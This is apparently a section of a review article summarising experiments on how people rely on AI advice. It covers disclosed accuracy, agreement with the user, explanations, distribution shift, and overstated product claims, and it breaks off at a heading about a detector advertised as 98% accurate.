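The account by Bhattacharya and colleagues depends on expectations, but higher expectations do not always make people use advice more. *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate, but did not use their advice more. Explicit accuracy information increased the use of advice from all three sources, and participants used the more accurate sources more.

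Within each source, people who thought the advice more accurate also used it more. The game-show experiment found the same pattern: people switched about four percentage points more often for each additional pick they expected the AI to get right. Neither correlation proves that expectations cause reliance. In the main game-show experiment, people gave their estimates after deciding whether to switch, so some may have rated the AI highly because they had just followed it.

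The findings would be consistent if people hold a vague expectation with little conviction and act more readily on an explicit number. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* reports greater reliance on advice, but whether this leads to better decisions depends on how the advice compares with what people would have decided alone.

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, studied how people use advice when they have no accuracy figure for its source, only their own expectations. At the University of Osaka, 87 students read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what percentage of each was written by a person rather than an older language model. They then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from another student and could revise their own.

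Students moved 59% of the way towards ChatGPT's estimates on average, but only 33% of the way towards other students'. The two sources were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 27.9 and 28.1 percentage points. Students also relied more on a source if they believed it was better at the task.

Partial reliance on advice can produce numerical estimates more accurate than both the person's and the advisor's, which indiscriminate switching cannot do on a two-option question. Suppose the true figure is 70%, the person says 50% and the advisor says 80%. Their errors are 20 and 10 points, but the average of their estimates, 65%, is off by only 5. When two unbiased estimates are equally accurate, the best weight for each is one half. The students with ChatGPT's advice gave it close to this weight, and their average error fell from 29.7 points to 26.6, below ChatGPT's own. Those with advice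 from other students gave it too little weight, and their error fell only from 28.7 to 27.3.

Here a true accuracy figure might have been most useful for the human advice, by showing people that it deserved more weight. Such a figure may also be useful when people overrate advice. In later sessions, students gave linguists' estimates slightly more weight than ChatGPT's (0.55 against 0.51), although the linguists' average error was about three points larger. The students did not know that the linguists had no financial incentive to be accurate.

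Fu and Hanaki find that revising an estimate helped mainly when the advice was good. When the advice was poor, ChatGPT's was less likely than a fellow student's to improve the answer, probably because students moved further towards it. High expectations therefore increase both the benefit of good advice and the damage from bad advice. Similarly, the game-show participants gained from one undisclosed AI and lost from another.

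### When disclosure helps

The next table compares the change in reliance with the gap between the AI's accuracy and people's own. The gap is measured on the questions people answered, regardless of the stated accuracy.

| Task and stated accuracy | AI's accuracy minus people's own | Change in reliance | Change in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, 87% | +36 points | Up | Up by 12.7 points |
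| Game show, 20% | −8 points | Down | Perhaps up by about 3 points |
| Game show, 40% | About zero | Down | Up, possibly by chance |
| Game show, 60% | +23 points | None detected | None detected |
| Loans, 75% | +27 points | None detected | None detected |
| Animals and crowds, 72% to 93%, with other information | −9 and −22 points | Up, clearly only for crowds | No improvement when the advice was wrong |

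Disclosing accuracy clearly improved decisions in only one of these cases, where the model was far more accurate than its users and disclosure made them follow it more. Disclosure probably also helped with the worst game-show advisor, by making people follow it less. That benefit was small because people were not much more accurate than the AI on those transcripts.

Disclosing an AI's accuracy raises reliance without improving decisions when the AI is no better than the person on the cases at hand. A high figure is then harmful even if it is true of the test it came from. By contrast, the false "50%" on the hotel reviews raised reliance for no good reason, but people benefited because the model was so accurate.

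Disclosing the AI's accuracy has neither effect when the figure matches what people already expect, or when they believe they are as good as the AI. In both the loan task and the game show with the 60% accurate AI, people could have gained a great deal by following the AI more. The game-show participants already expected about 60% accuracy, so the figure gave them no reason to change. It would probably have helped them more to learn that they themselves were right on only 37% of the transcripts.

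## Advice without feedback: how people judge an AI they cannot score

In the speed-dating experiments of Yin and colleagues, people saw a score for the model after 20 predictions. In the ship-classification experiments, they learned the right answer after every case. Outside a laboratory, people seldom get either kind of feedback. The result of a long-term investment takes years to arrive, and a college that rejects an applicant on an AI's advice never finds out how that applicant would have done. Lu and Yin (2021) studied such situations in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* and found that people rely more on a model if it has given the same answers as they did on cases where they felt confident.

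### Three models with the same accuracy

Lu and Yin reused the speed-dating task. In a pilot study, 315 people made predictions about a sample of 214 meetings and rated their confidence, so the researchers knew which meetings people tend to feel sure about. In the first experiment, 301 people judged 20 of those meetings, then ten that people tend to feel unsure about. They received no accuracy figure and no feedback.

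Of the 20 meetings that people in the pilot felt sure about, most people were right about 14 and wrong about the other six. Lu and Yin scripted three models that were each right about a different set of 14 of these meetings.

| Planned agreement with the majority | Right where most people were right | Right where most people were wrong | Measured agreement with participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 45% |
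| 70% | 11 of 14 | 3 of 6 | 67% |
| 100% | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 90% |

The model that agreed least with people could have improved their accuracy the most, because it was right on all six meetings that most people got wrong. Someone who knew when to follow it could have got all 20 right. The model that always matched the majority could not correct any of the majority's errors.

On the ten uncertain meetings, all three groups saw the same predictions, seven of them right. People who had used the 100% model followed these predictions more than people who had used the 40% model, by 0.34 standard deviations for agreement and 0.49 for switching. The difference in switching is about as large as the difference in the first speed-dating experiment between people who had read a high accuracy figure and people who had read a low one. Participants also thought the models they had agreed with more were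 more accurate, competent and reliable.

Participants relied more on the model's predictions whether those predictions were right or wrong. This would still have helped anyone who was right on fewer than 70% of the uncertain meetings. But participants would probably have relied just as much on a model that did far worse on those meetings, because they had judged it on different ones.

### When agreement is good evidence

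Agreement can be a sensible substitute for a score. Suppose a person is right with probability *h* and an AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. On a question with two options, they give the same answer with probability

*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate AI on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only an eight-point difference in agreement. For a person who is right 60% of the time, the difference in agreement is four points. Someone who is guessing most needs good advice, but will agree with every AI half the time and so cannot use agreement to tell which AI is better.

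The difference is also hard to notice over a short run of questions. After 20 questions with each AI, there would be only about a 64% chance that the person who is 70% accurate had agreed more often with the better one.

People who treat an AI's agreement with them as a direct measure of its accuracy will also underrate a good AI. If they correctly believe they are right 70% of the time, and the 80% accurate AI agrees with them on 62% of questions, they will judge it less accurate than themselves. This may be one reason people often rely too little on an accurate AI before they see its score.

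Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) argue in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* that whether an adviser agrees with you can tell you more about the adviser when you are confident in your own answer. If you are 80% sure of an answer and an adviser disagrees, there is a 20% chance that the adviser is right. If you are guessing, the disagreement tells you almost nothing about the adviser.

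Suppose a person answers 100 questions. They feel sure on 50 and get 45 right, and they guess on the other 50 and get 25 right. The table shows how three advisers would compare. The final score assumes the person keeps the answers they feel sure about and follows the adviser on the rest.

| Adviser | Accuracy | Agreement when sure | Agreement when guessing | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 80% | 37 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 85 |
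| Independent errors | 60% | 29 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 75 |
| Same answers when the person is sure, guesses otherwise | 70% | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70 |

The two independent advisers differ by 16 points in how often they agree with the person on questions where the person feels sure, twice the overall difference. If the person knows that they are right on 90% of those questions, they can also work out the better adviser's accuracy. That adviser agrees with them on 74% of those questions, and reversing the formula gives (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 80%.

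The method fails with the third adviser, which looks perfect because it agrees with every answer the person feels sure about, including the five wrong ones. Yet it is less accurate than the first adviser and adds nothing to the person's own score of 70. This could easily happen with a real AI, for example if its training data contained popular misconceptions that the user shares.

### Experiments with accurate and agreeable advisers

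Pescetelli and Yeung tested these ideas with a task in which people saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which contained more. The computer adjusted the difficulty so everyone was right about 71% of the time. After answering and rating their confidence, participants saw an adviser's photograph and heard a recorded voice give an opinion. They could then revise their answer. Half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

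In the first experiment, 46 people worked with four advisers, two 80% accurate and two 60% accurate. The advisers' errors did not depend on the participant's answers. People trusted the more accurate advisers more and changed their confidence more in response to their advice. Feedback made no detectable difference to either effect, but with only 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Among people without feedback, accuracy had a significant effect on how much the advice influenced them (*p* = 0.01) but not on their trust ratings (*p* = 0.07).

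The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. The advisers were correct about 80% or 60% of the time and agreed with the participant's first answer about 80% or 60% of the time, with all four combinations tested. Without feedback, agreement explained about 18% of the variation in trust ratings, and accuracy had no detectable effect. With feedback, accuracy explained about 20%, but agreement still explained about 6%.

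One of these advisers, which was 60% accurate, agreed with 79% of people's right answers and 83% of their wrong ones, so its agreement was slight evidence that the person had made a mistake.

People without feedback distinguished accurate from inaccurate advisers a little better in their behaviour than in their ratings. The accurate advisers seemed to influence them more, though this result was borderline (*p* = 0.05). Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people's own confidence helped, because people tend to feel surer when they are right, and the accurate advisers agreed with more of their right answers.

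In the third experiment, the researchers gave 48 people three advisers with equal accuracy (70%) and equal overall agreement (58%). One agreed more often with right answers the person felt sure about, and another with those the person felt unsure about. The third adviser's agreement did not depend on confidence. People without feedback gave the highest trust ratings to the adviser who agreed more when they felt sure, but people with feedback trusted that adviser least and preferred the one who agreed more when they felt unsure. The preferred adviser was more useful because it supported right answers they might otherwise have abandoned.

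The confidence explanation predicted that people without feedback would give their lowest ratings to the adviser who agreed when they felt unsure. They instead gave their lowest ratings to the adviser whose agreement did not depend on their confidence, although the difference between the two was not significant. The advisers had human faces and voices, so this study alone cannot show that people judge an AI in the same way.

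### What a score adds

Lu and Yin's second experiment tested whether agreement still matters once people learn the model's score. After the first 20 meetings, 466 new participants learned the model's score on those meetings, which was 50% or 80% correct, but not their own. The model had matched the majority's answer on 50% or 80% of the same meetings.

People relied more on the model that had scored 80%, by 0.39 standard deviations for agreement and 0.32 for switching. How often the model had matched the majority had no significant overall effect. Lu and Yin conclude that people mostly use the score once they have one. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two rates of matching the majority were only half as far apart as the highest and lowest rates in the first experiment. If that halved the effect, this experiment had about a 75% chance of detecting it in switching and only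 a 45% chance in agreement.

The model's score may also have changed what people inferred from agreeing with it. After the model scored 80%, people who had often agreed with it switched to its answers slightly less than people who had often disagreed. That difference was not significant by itself (*p* = 0.166), but the effect of agreement on switching depended significantly on the model's score (*p* = 0.029). Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt their own ability.

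The formula for agreement supports this explanation. Suppose a model is 80% accurate and your errors are independent of its errors. If it agrees with you half the time, you are right only 50% of the time and should follow it. If it agrees with you 80% of the time, you must always be right and don't need it. But a model that is 50% accurate will agree with you half the time however accurate you are, so you can't use agreement to judge your own accuracy. In the experiment, agreement made little difference to how often people switched after a score of 50%.

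After learning that the model had scored 80%, people still gave it higher trust ratings (for competence, reliability and understandability) if it had agreed with them more, but they did not rely on it more.

### Confident and unsure disagreements

In the first two experiments, people felt sure about nearly all the meetings in the first half. Lu and Yin's third experiment, with 402 people, mixed cases people felt sure about with cases they didn't, and gave nobody a score. All four models were right on ten of the first 12 meetings and matched the majority on eight. The models differed in whether their agreements and disagreements with the majority were mostly on cases where people felt sure.

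People who had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about relied on it about 0.28 standard deviations less if it had also contradicted them on such cases. For people who had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt unsure about, being contradicted when they felt sure made no detectable difference. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel unsure of their own judgment may therefore miss a useful sign that the model is wrong.

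Participants' estimates of accuracy help explain this. Those who had agreed with the model on uncertain cases gave lower estimates of its accuracy, but also of their own. The gap between the two estimates followed roughly the same pattern as participants' reliance on the model.

This experiment is less conclusive than the first. The groups judged different meetings, and their actual agreement with the models differed. To correct for this, Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 people who had agreed with the model on at most eight meetings. Because a person's group affected how often they agreed, this selection could have made the remaining groups differ in other ways.

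### Explanations that change the impression

An AI's explanations can also affect how accurate it seems. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then label them again while seeing a classifier's answers. The classifiers were 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. Some participants also saw four words highlighted in each tweet, either those that had most influenced the classifier or words chosen at random. The analysis covered 286 people in nine groups.

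The table gives average trust scores and the share of chances on which people changed a right label to match the classifier's wrong one.

| Classifier and highlighting | Trust score | Wrong labels adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate, none | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% accurate, influential words | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% accurate, random words | 2.7 | 17% |
| 76% accurate, none | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% accurate, influential words | 2.6 | 12% |
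| 76% accurate, random words | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% accurate, none | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% accurate, influential words | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% accurate, random words | 2.0 | 7% |

Accuracy had the largest effect on trust, but highlighting lowered trust in the best classifier (97%), and random highlighting lowered trust in the middle one. People said they trusted the best classifier most when it gave no explanation, yet they adopted its errors most often when it highlighted the influential words. The finding about errors rests on very few cases, because the best classifier made at most about one error per person. With around 30 people in a group, 36% is about 11 people and 6% is about two. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous.

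The classifier with 3% accuracy always gave the opposite label to the one with 97% accuracy, so a person who reversed all its answers would have been right 97% of the time. Participants still rated it much less predictable than the 97% classifier, which suggests that they took "predictable" to mean "accurate".

*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that explanations could change people's estimates of a classifier's accuracy even when every error was easy to see. Sixty students looked at 40 pictures of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier that was 70% or 95% accurate. Some also saw red boxes over the parts of the picture that had supposedly determined the label. The boxes marked either features such as eyes and ears or unhelpful areas such as the background.

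The students then predicted whether the classifier would be right on 50 new pictures and estimated its accuracy as a percentage. On both measures, students who had seen boxes over unhelpful areas gave lower estimates than those who had seen no explanation. Sensible boxes did not raise estimates above those of the group without explanations. Explanations accounted for about 29% of the variation in error on the first measure and 13% on the second, though each group had only ten people.

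Nourani and colleagues call the lower estimates underestimation because the classifier had done better on the first 40 pictures. But some pessimism about the new pictures was reasonable. A classifier that recognises dogs by the grass behind them may have been lucky with the first set and could fail on a dog indoors. Poor reasons for right answers are evidence about future accuracy that a score doesn't include. The final percentage is harder to defend if students meant it to summarise what they had seen. The experiment did not measure reliance, because students never used the classifier's answers to make their own decisions.

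### Checking answers in real conversations

Participants in these experiments had to answer every question. People talking to a chatbot can also ask for evidence or point out a mistake. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for such replies in 489,283 pairs, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The conversations came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared chats, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to take part.

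In 368,644 pairs, the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it. Users visibly questioned the answer in 28.7% of these replies (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). Biswas and Lin call it checking when users asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") and challenging when they disputed the answer.

A language model labeled the replies, and one person then labeled a sample of them without seeing the model's labels. The person agreed with 89% of the model's "checking" labels, 92% of its "challenging" labels and 81% of its "accepting" labels. If all the replies wrongly labeled "accepting" were really checks or challenges, the true rate would be around 40%.

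Most users had little in the conversation to check an answer against. About 32% of the chatbots' answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, though the true figure may be nearer 21% because the detection software often flagged answers that made no such appeal. Only 1.3% contained a web address, but the saved conversations may lack links that users saw on the screen.

Users challenged an answer 35% of the time after challenging the previous one, compared with 10% after accepting it. Most of this difference came from some conversations containing many more challenges than others, perhaps because the user was more sceptical or the chatbot kept making mistakes. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, about three quarters of the difference remained. The difference is therefore weak evidence that users stopped trusting the chatbot once they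 had caught a mistake.

How often users visibly question answers is a poor measure of how much they rely on them. Someone who moves on without comment may have believed the answer, checked it elsewhere or decided to ignore it. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may still act on the answer. The study also excludes anyone who left the conversation after the answer. Its records do not show whether the chatbot or the user was right, so it is impossible to tell from them whether people questioned wrong answers more often than right ones.

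## Distribution shift: when the stated accuracy stops holding

A stated accuracy comes from a test on particular cases, and it can stop holding when the AI is used on different ones. Even a figure that was correct when measured can then mislead people. Users who get no feedback may keep relying on it long after it has become wrong.

### How a true figure fails

Suppose a model is right on 95% of common cases and 55% of rare ones. If one test case in ten is rare, the model's overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55%, or 91%. The table shows how this accuracy falls as rare cases become more frequent.

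| Share of rare cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 25% | 85% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 63% |

The model and its accuracy on each kind of case are the same in every row. This is an example of covariate shift, where the kinds of cases that arrive change but the right answer to any given case stays the same. Other shifts change the right answers. For example, a model that learned house prices before a crash will overvalue the same houses afterwards, and no breakdown of its old test results can reveal this.

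*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes models that do very well on test data and then fail badly when the data change. Using a model can cause this change. If a lender starts to approve loans using a model that associates formal shoes with repayment, applicants will buy formal shoes without becoming any more likely to repay.

A person who is right on 70% of both common and rare cases should follow the model on the common cases and keep their own answers on the rare ones. If they know only that the model is 91% accurate, they will probably follow it on everything. They would then get 15 fewer answers right per 100 rare cases, which lowers their overall accuracy by 1.5 percentage points when a tenth of cases are rare and by 7.5 points when half are.

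Developers may not know which cases their model handles badly. MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a method for finding them, developed by a researcher named Salaudeen. People often expect the models that score best in one setting to score best in another. Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting, applied them to data from a second, and looked for groups of cases there that the best models from the first setting tended to get wrong. The expectation failed for these groups, which an average over the whole second setting can hide.

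### What one figure hides about a disease detector

A shift can also change how often each answer is correct. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a screening tool that was trained on data from a dengue outbreak and later diagnoses dengue too often. The cause is class imbalance, which means the training data contain far more examples of some answers than others.

Suppose 80 of every 100 patients in the outbreak have dengue. The tool recognises 95% of dengue cases, but it also diagnoses dengue in half of the patients who have a cold or influenza, and gets the other half right. After the outbreak, only five in 100 patients have dengue.

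| | During the outbreak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 52% |
| Share of dengue diagnoses that are right | 88% | 9% |
| Share of other diagnoses that are right | 71% | Over 99% |

Updating the overall figure to 52% would not help users much, because they could not tell from it that they should now ignore nearly every dengue diagnosis and accept nearly every other one.

An accuracy of 50% would have described both systems in von Felten and colleagues' experiment, yet participants largely stopped taking advice from the one that leaned towards dengue. They may have formed one low opinion of that system and applied it to all its diagnoses.

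The experiment also looked at base rate neglect, people's tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Participants learned how common each disease was from words such as "very often" or "rarely". Von Felten and colleagues report that this human bias and the system's bias reinforced each other, and that people's reliance on the balanced system became more appropriate over time. They decided to analyse changes over repeated cases after registering their plan, and the study had only 46 participants, so the results about gradual change need confirmation.

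### Reliance on unfamiliar cases

In most experiments on AI advice, the cases resemble the model's training data. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) argues that this limits what people can contribute, because the model performs best on such cases. The person in the example above can improve on the model's answers only where it is 55% accurate, not where it is 95% accurate.

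People need to rely on a model less when a case is unlike its training data. In *You'd Better Stop!*, a randomised experiment on covariate shift, Chiang and Yin (2021) found that people relied on the model more for such cases than for familiar ones. Making people aware that the model's performance could differ between kinds of data reduced this over-reliance, but letting them view charts of the data and the model's performance did not seem to help.

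Relying more on a model in unfamiliar cases is sometimes the right choice, because cases that are unusual for the model are often unusual for people too. If a person's own accuracy falls from 70% to 50% on rare cases, they still do better by following a model that is 55% accurate on those cases. People who feel unsure may turn to the model for this reason, but they can't tell from their own uncertainty whether the model is also less accurate.

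In 2022, Chiang and Yin tested short lessons on machine learning, varying whether they were interactive and whether they covered the particular model people would use. A lesson about that model made people who were good at the task rely on the model less for unfamiliar cases where it was likely to mislead them. No lesson changed the reliance of people who were bad at the task. This would make sense if the lesson taught people when to doubt the model, since only the better performers had a good alternative to its advice. The tutorial in He and colleagues' logic experiment, which showed people their own mistakes, had no significant effect on overall reliance.

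### Advice that gets worse partway through

The unfamiliar cases in these studies looked different from the others, but Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, made the advice worse without visibly changing the cases. At Paderborn University and online, 131 people classified 216 images twice, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice from a simulated AI. Some judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. Others sorted geometric shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples.

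The images came in nine blocks of 24. The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first three blocks, then 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and 90% again in the last three. Participants had read that the AI did very well in a validation test but could still make errors. That description fitted the first three blocks but not the next three.

People's performance fell during the bad blocks and recovered afterwards. Peters and Scharlau measure it with *d*′, which is zero for someone who can't tell the two categories apart and rises as they get better at it. For a person with no leaning towards either answer, the group averages correspond to about 84% correct before the decline, 75% during it and 84% after. People remained more accurate than the AI, which averaged 60% in the bad blocks.

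Over the whole session, participants accepted 86% of the right advice and 45% of the wrong advice. The published counts imply that their final answers were 79% correct, compared with about 67% when they worked alone and 80% for the AI. They did no better after the decline than before it, although Peters and Scharlau had expected them to learn to reject bad advice after receiving some.

When the advice contradicted participants' answers from the first session, they adopted it 74% of the time if it was right and 35% if it was wrong. This gap probably exaggerates how well people recognised bad advice. Their first answers were at least a day old in the laboratory version, and some participants had practised again since, so people would have corrected some of their errors without any advice.

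The article's findings on trust are inconsistent. According to its results, discussion and conclusion, trust fell and distrust rose after the worst blocks, and neither recovered when the advice improved. The abstract reports the reverse, and the published regression coefficients, taken at face value, agree with the abstract. Performance recovered whichever version is right, and if trust did fall and stay low, people kept using the advice anyway.

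### An instruction to stay sceptical

About half of the participants also read that human intuition was a useful guide to the AI's errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

| | Sceptical instruction | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 44% | 46% |
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 86% |
| Final answers correct | 79.2% | 79.4% |

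The abstract concludes that the instruction made performance worse, but these differences are tiny, and it is safer to conclude only that the instruction did not help overall. A more detailed analysis found that people given the sceptical instruction gained slightly less from right advice (by 0.13 in *d*′), while wrong advice did not reliably harm them less. The instruction seemed to help in one of the four versions of the experiment and to hurt slightly in two.

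Both groups had read that the AI could make errors, so the experiment tested the effect of urging people to be careful on top of that warning. Participants read the instruction only at the start, up to 72 images before the advice got worse. Peters and Scharlau compare the instruction to the disclaimers on chatbots, and cite a study by Bo and colleagues (2024) in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance.

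For two thirds of the session, the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so people who doubted it equally throughout would have lost more right answers in those blocks than they saved in the others. They needed to notice when its accuracy declined and become more sceptical then.

### Why people may not notice

Peters and Scharlau describe feedback only for the practice rounds, so participants apparently had to detect the decline by noticing that they disagreed with the AI more often. Disagreement is a weak signal. The table shows what a person could expect in a block of 24 images if they are right 67% of the time and their errors are independent of the AI's.

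| AI's accuracy | AI's errors | Disagreements with the person |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| 75% | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 60% | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| 45% | 13.2 | 12.4 |

The AI makes more than five times as many errors in the worst block as in a good one, but the person disagrees with it only about 40% more often. Most disagreements in the good blocks come from the person's own mistakes. As the AI gets worse, it makes some of the same mistakes, so those disagreements disappear.

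Lu and Yin found that people without feedback judge a model mainly by whether it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure. A shift that brings in unfamiliar cases may not change that judgment, because the model can still agree with them on every familiar case while making its new errors on cases where they are unsure.

Feedback makes a decline in accuracy easier to detect, as it did for participants in the ship-classification experiments, but users can still miss the decline if they check only a few answers. If a model's accuracy has dropped from 91% to 75%, a user who checks 20 answers will find 15 correct on average. A model that was still 91% accurate would get 15 or fewer right only about 3% of the time, so that result should make the user suspicious. However, the weakened model has about a 41% chance of getting 16 or more right, which would look much less alarming.

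People also have to remember which cases the stated figure covered to compare it with the results they see. According to *To Err Is AI!* (2024), people commonly get advice on data from unknown distributions and unfamiliar contexts. These users have no clear point at which to start doubting the figure.

### One assistant, three accuracies

With a general-purpose assistant, the kind of task can change from one message to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people's beliefs about an assistant carry over between tasks in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They gave 240 US adults one simulated AI for three tasks of ten questions each. It was right on 30% of questions about whether a sentence was grammatical, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied between participants.

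On each of the 7,200 trials, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers gave them no accuracy figure. The AI's average accuracy across the tasks was 60%, so stating that average would have overstated its accuracy by 30 points on grammar and understated it by 30 points on pictures.

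People carried some of their belief about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If someone's belief at the end of one task was ten points higher, their first estimate in the next was about three points higher, or 4.3 in a simpler analysis. They also adjusted somewhat for the task, moving their estimates upward by about seven points more when they began travel planning and nine points more when they began the picture questions, compared with grammar.

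Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. That standard seems too strict. An assistant that does badly at one task may be a poor system in general, so its record there is some evidence about how it will do at the next. Someone who had never heard of the assistant would have little other evidence.

Part of the link may also come from people who are optimistic about AI throughout. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation tended to give first estimates about eight points higher. The main analysis allows for lasting differences between people, but has only two observations per person from which to estimate them. The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task provides stronger evidence of carry-over, because it depended on the randomly assigned order. This accuracy predicted people's next first estimate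 when the analysis left out their stated beliefs, but had no detectable further effect once those beliefs were included.

### Half of a Bayesian step

Within each task, Biswas and colleagues compared people's changes of belief with those of an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule. After the *t*-th answer, the learner's belief should change by

(*f* − *m*) / (*n* + *t*).

Here *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the learner's belief beforehand, and *n* measures how firmly they held their starting belief. A learner with *n* = 4 treats that starting belief as if it came from four earlier answers.

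To estimate *n*, the researchers asked people at the start of each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Suppose someone begins at 60% and says a right answer would raise this to 68% and a wrong one would lower it to 48%. Then *n* = 4, since (0 − 0.60) / (4 + 1) = −0.12, and the benchmark for a wrong first answer from the AI is a fall of 12 points.

Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but on average only 52% as far as the benchmark. The person in the example would lower their belief to about 54% instead of 48%. Someone who reacts this weakly will take longer to discover whether an assistant is good or bad at a new task.

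The true shortfall could be smaller, because the benchmark depends on answers to two hypothetical questions that many people find hard. Random error in those answers makes the link between actual and ideal changes look weaker than it is. The strictest quality check left the researchers with only 3,430 usable updates. Looser checks left up to 6,560 and gave similar results, between 47% and 49%, but included more doubtful answers.

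The analysis removed each person's average change within a task, so the half-rate measures how differently people reacted to single successes and failures. It does not directly measure how far their beliefs were from the AI's true accuracy after ten questions.

In an analysis that included both people's beliefs about the AI and their self-confidence, a ten-point rise in belief raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about 21%, and a ten-point rise in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI are the main influence, but the difference in size between the two effects is small enough that it could be due to chance.

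The design tied each accuracy level to one task, so it cannot separate the effect of the AI being 30% accurate from the effect of the question being about grammar. It also showed people the right answer every time. Users of real assistants often have to rely on an impression they formed on a task they can check, such as fixing a sentence, when they turn to one they can't.

### Separate figures, test conditions and warnings

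The simplest remedy is to state the accuracy for each kind of case. Biswas and colleagues recommend reliability indicators for each domain, though they did not test them. For the model in the first example, users would see "95% on common cases, 55% on rare ones". These figures remain true when the mix of cases changes, but they help only if users can tell which kind of case they have.

A warning on unusual cases does this sorting for them. The software behind the warning measures how far a new case is from the training data, and this software also makes mistakes. Suppose it flags 80% of rare cases and mistakenly flags 5% of common ones. The next table gives the final accuracy of a person who is right on 70% of each kind.

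| What the person knows and does | A tenth of cases rare | Half of cases rare |
|---|---|---|
| Reads "91% accurate" and always follows the model | 91.0% | 75.0% |
| Reads separate figures, recognises every rare case and follows the model only on common ones | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Keeps their own answer on flagged cases and follows the model on the rest | 91.1% | 80.4% |
| Decides that the test does not apply and ignores the model | 70.0% | 70.0% |

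Warnings barely raise accuracy when rare cases are a small share of the total. Of 125 flagged cases in 1,000, 45 are common ones that the model handles well, so it is right on 69% of flagged cases and the person does no better by taking over. When rare cases make up half of the total, the model is right on 57% of flagged cases, and the same warnings raise accuracy by more than five percentage points. The warnings therefore become useful when the stated overall accuracy no longer holds, even if nobody has measured the new mix of cases.

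*Warnings and Endorsements* considers both kinds of message as ways to help people work with an AI when some cases are outliers, or far from the usual ones. Endorsing advice on ordinary cases could matter as much as warning about strange ones, since people in many of the advice experiments rejected much correct advice. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) used software that detects unfamiliar data to give each prediction of a health model a score. People said they were more willing to act on high-scoring results, but stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual decisions.

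Developers could also describe the test itself, for example "91% accurate on patients at two city hospitals in 2024". This takes little effort and would give a doctor at a rural clinic a reason to be careful. But the doctor still wouldn't know how accurate the model is at the clinic, and might reject advice that would have helped. In the last row of the table, where half of the cases are rare, the model is still right 75% of the time, so a person who is right 70% of the time loses accuracy by rejecting it completely.

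The description of the test can help buyers notice a problem that would not trigger a warning. After a crash, a house can look exactly like the houses in the training data but sell for half the price. Software that warns about unusual houses will not flag it, but a buyer who reads that the test used prices from before the crash can see that the stated accuracy may no longer hold.

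## Overstated claims: products less accurate than advertised

A true test result can also mislead when a company advertises it as applying to work the test did not cover. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against a company for doing this with a detector of AI-written text. Hospitals had a similar problem with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nobody measured how users of either product changed their reliance on it, so the evidence on how people react to an AI that is less accurate than advertised comes from experiments.

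### A detector advertised as 98% accurate

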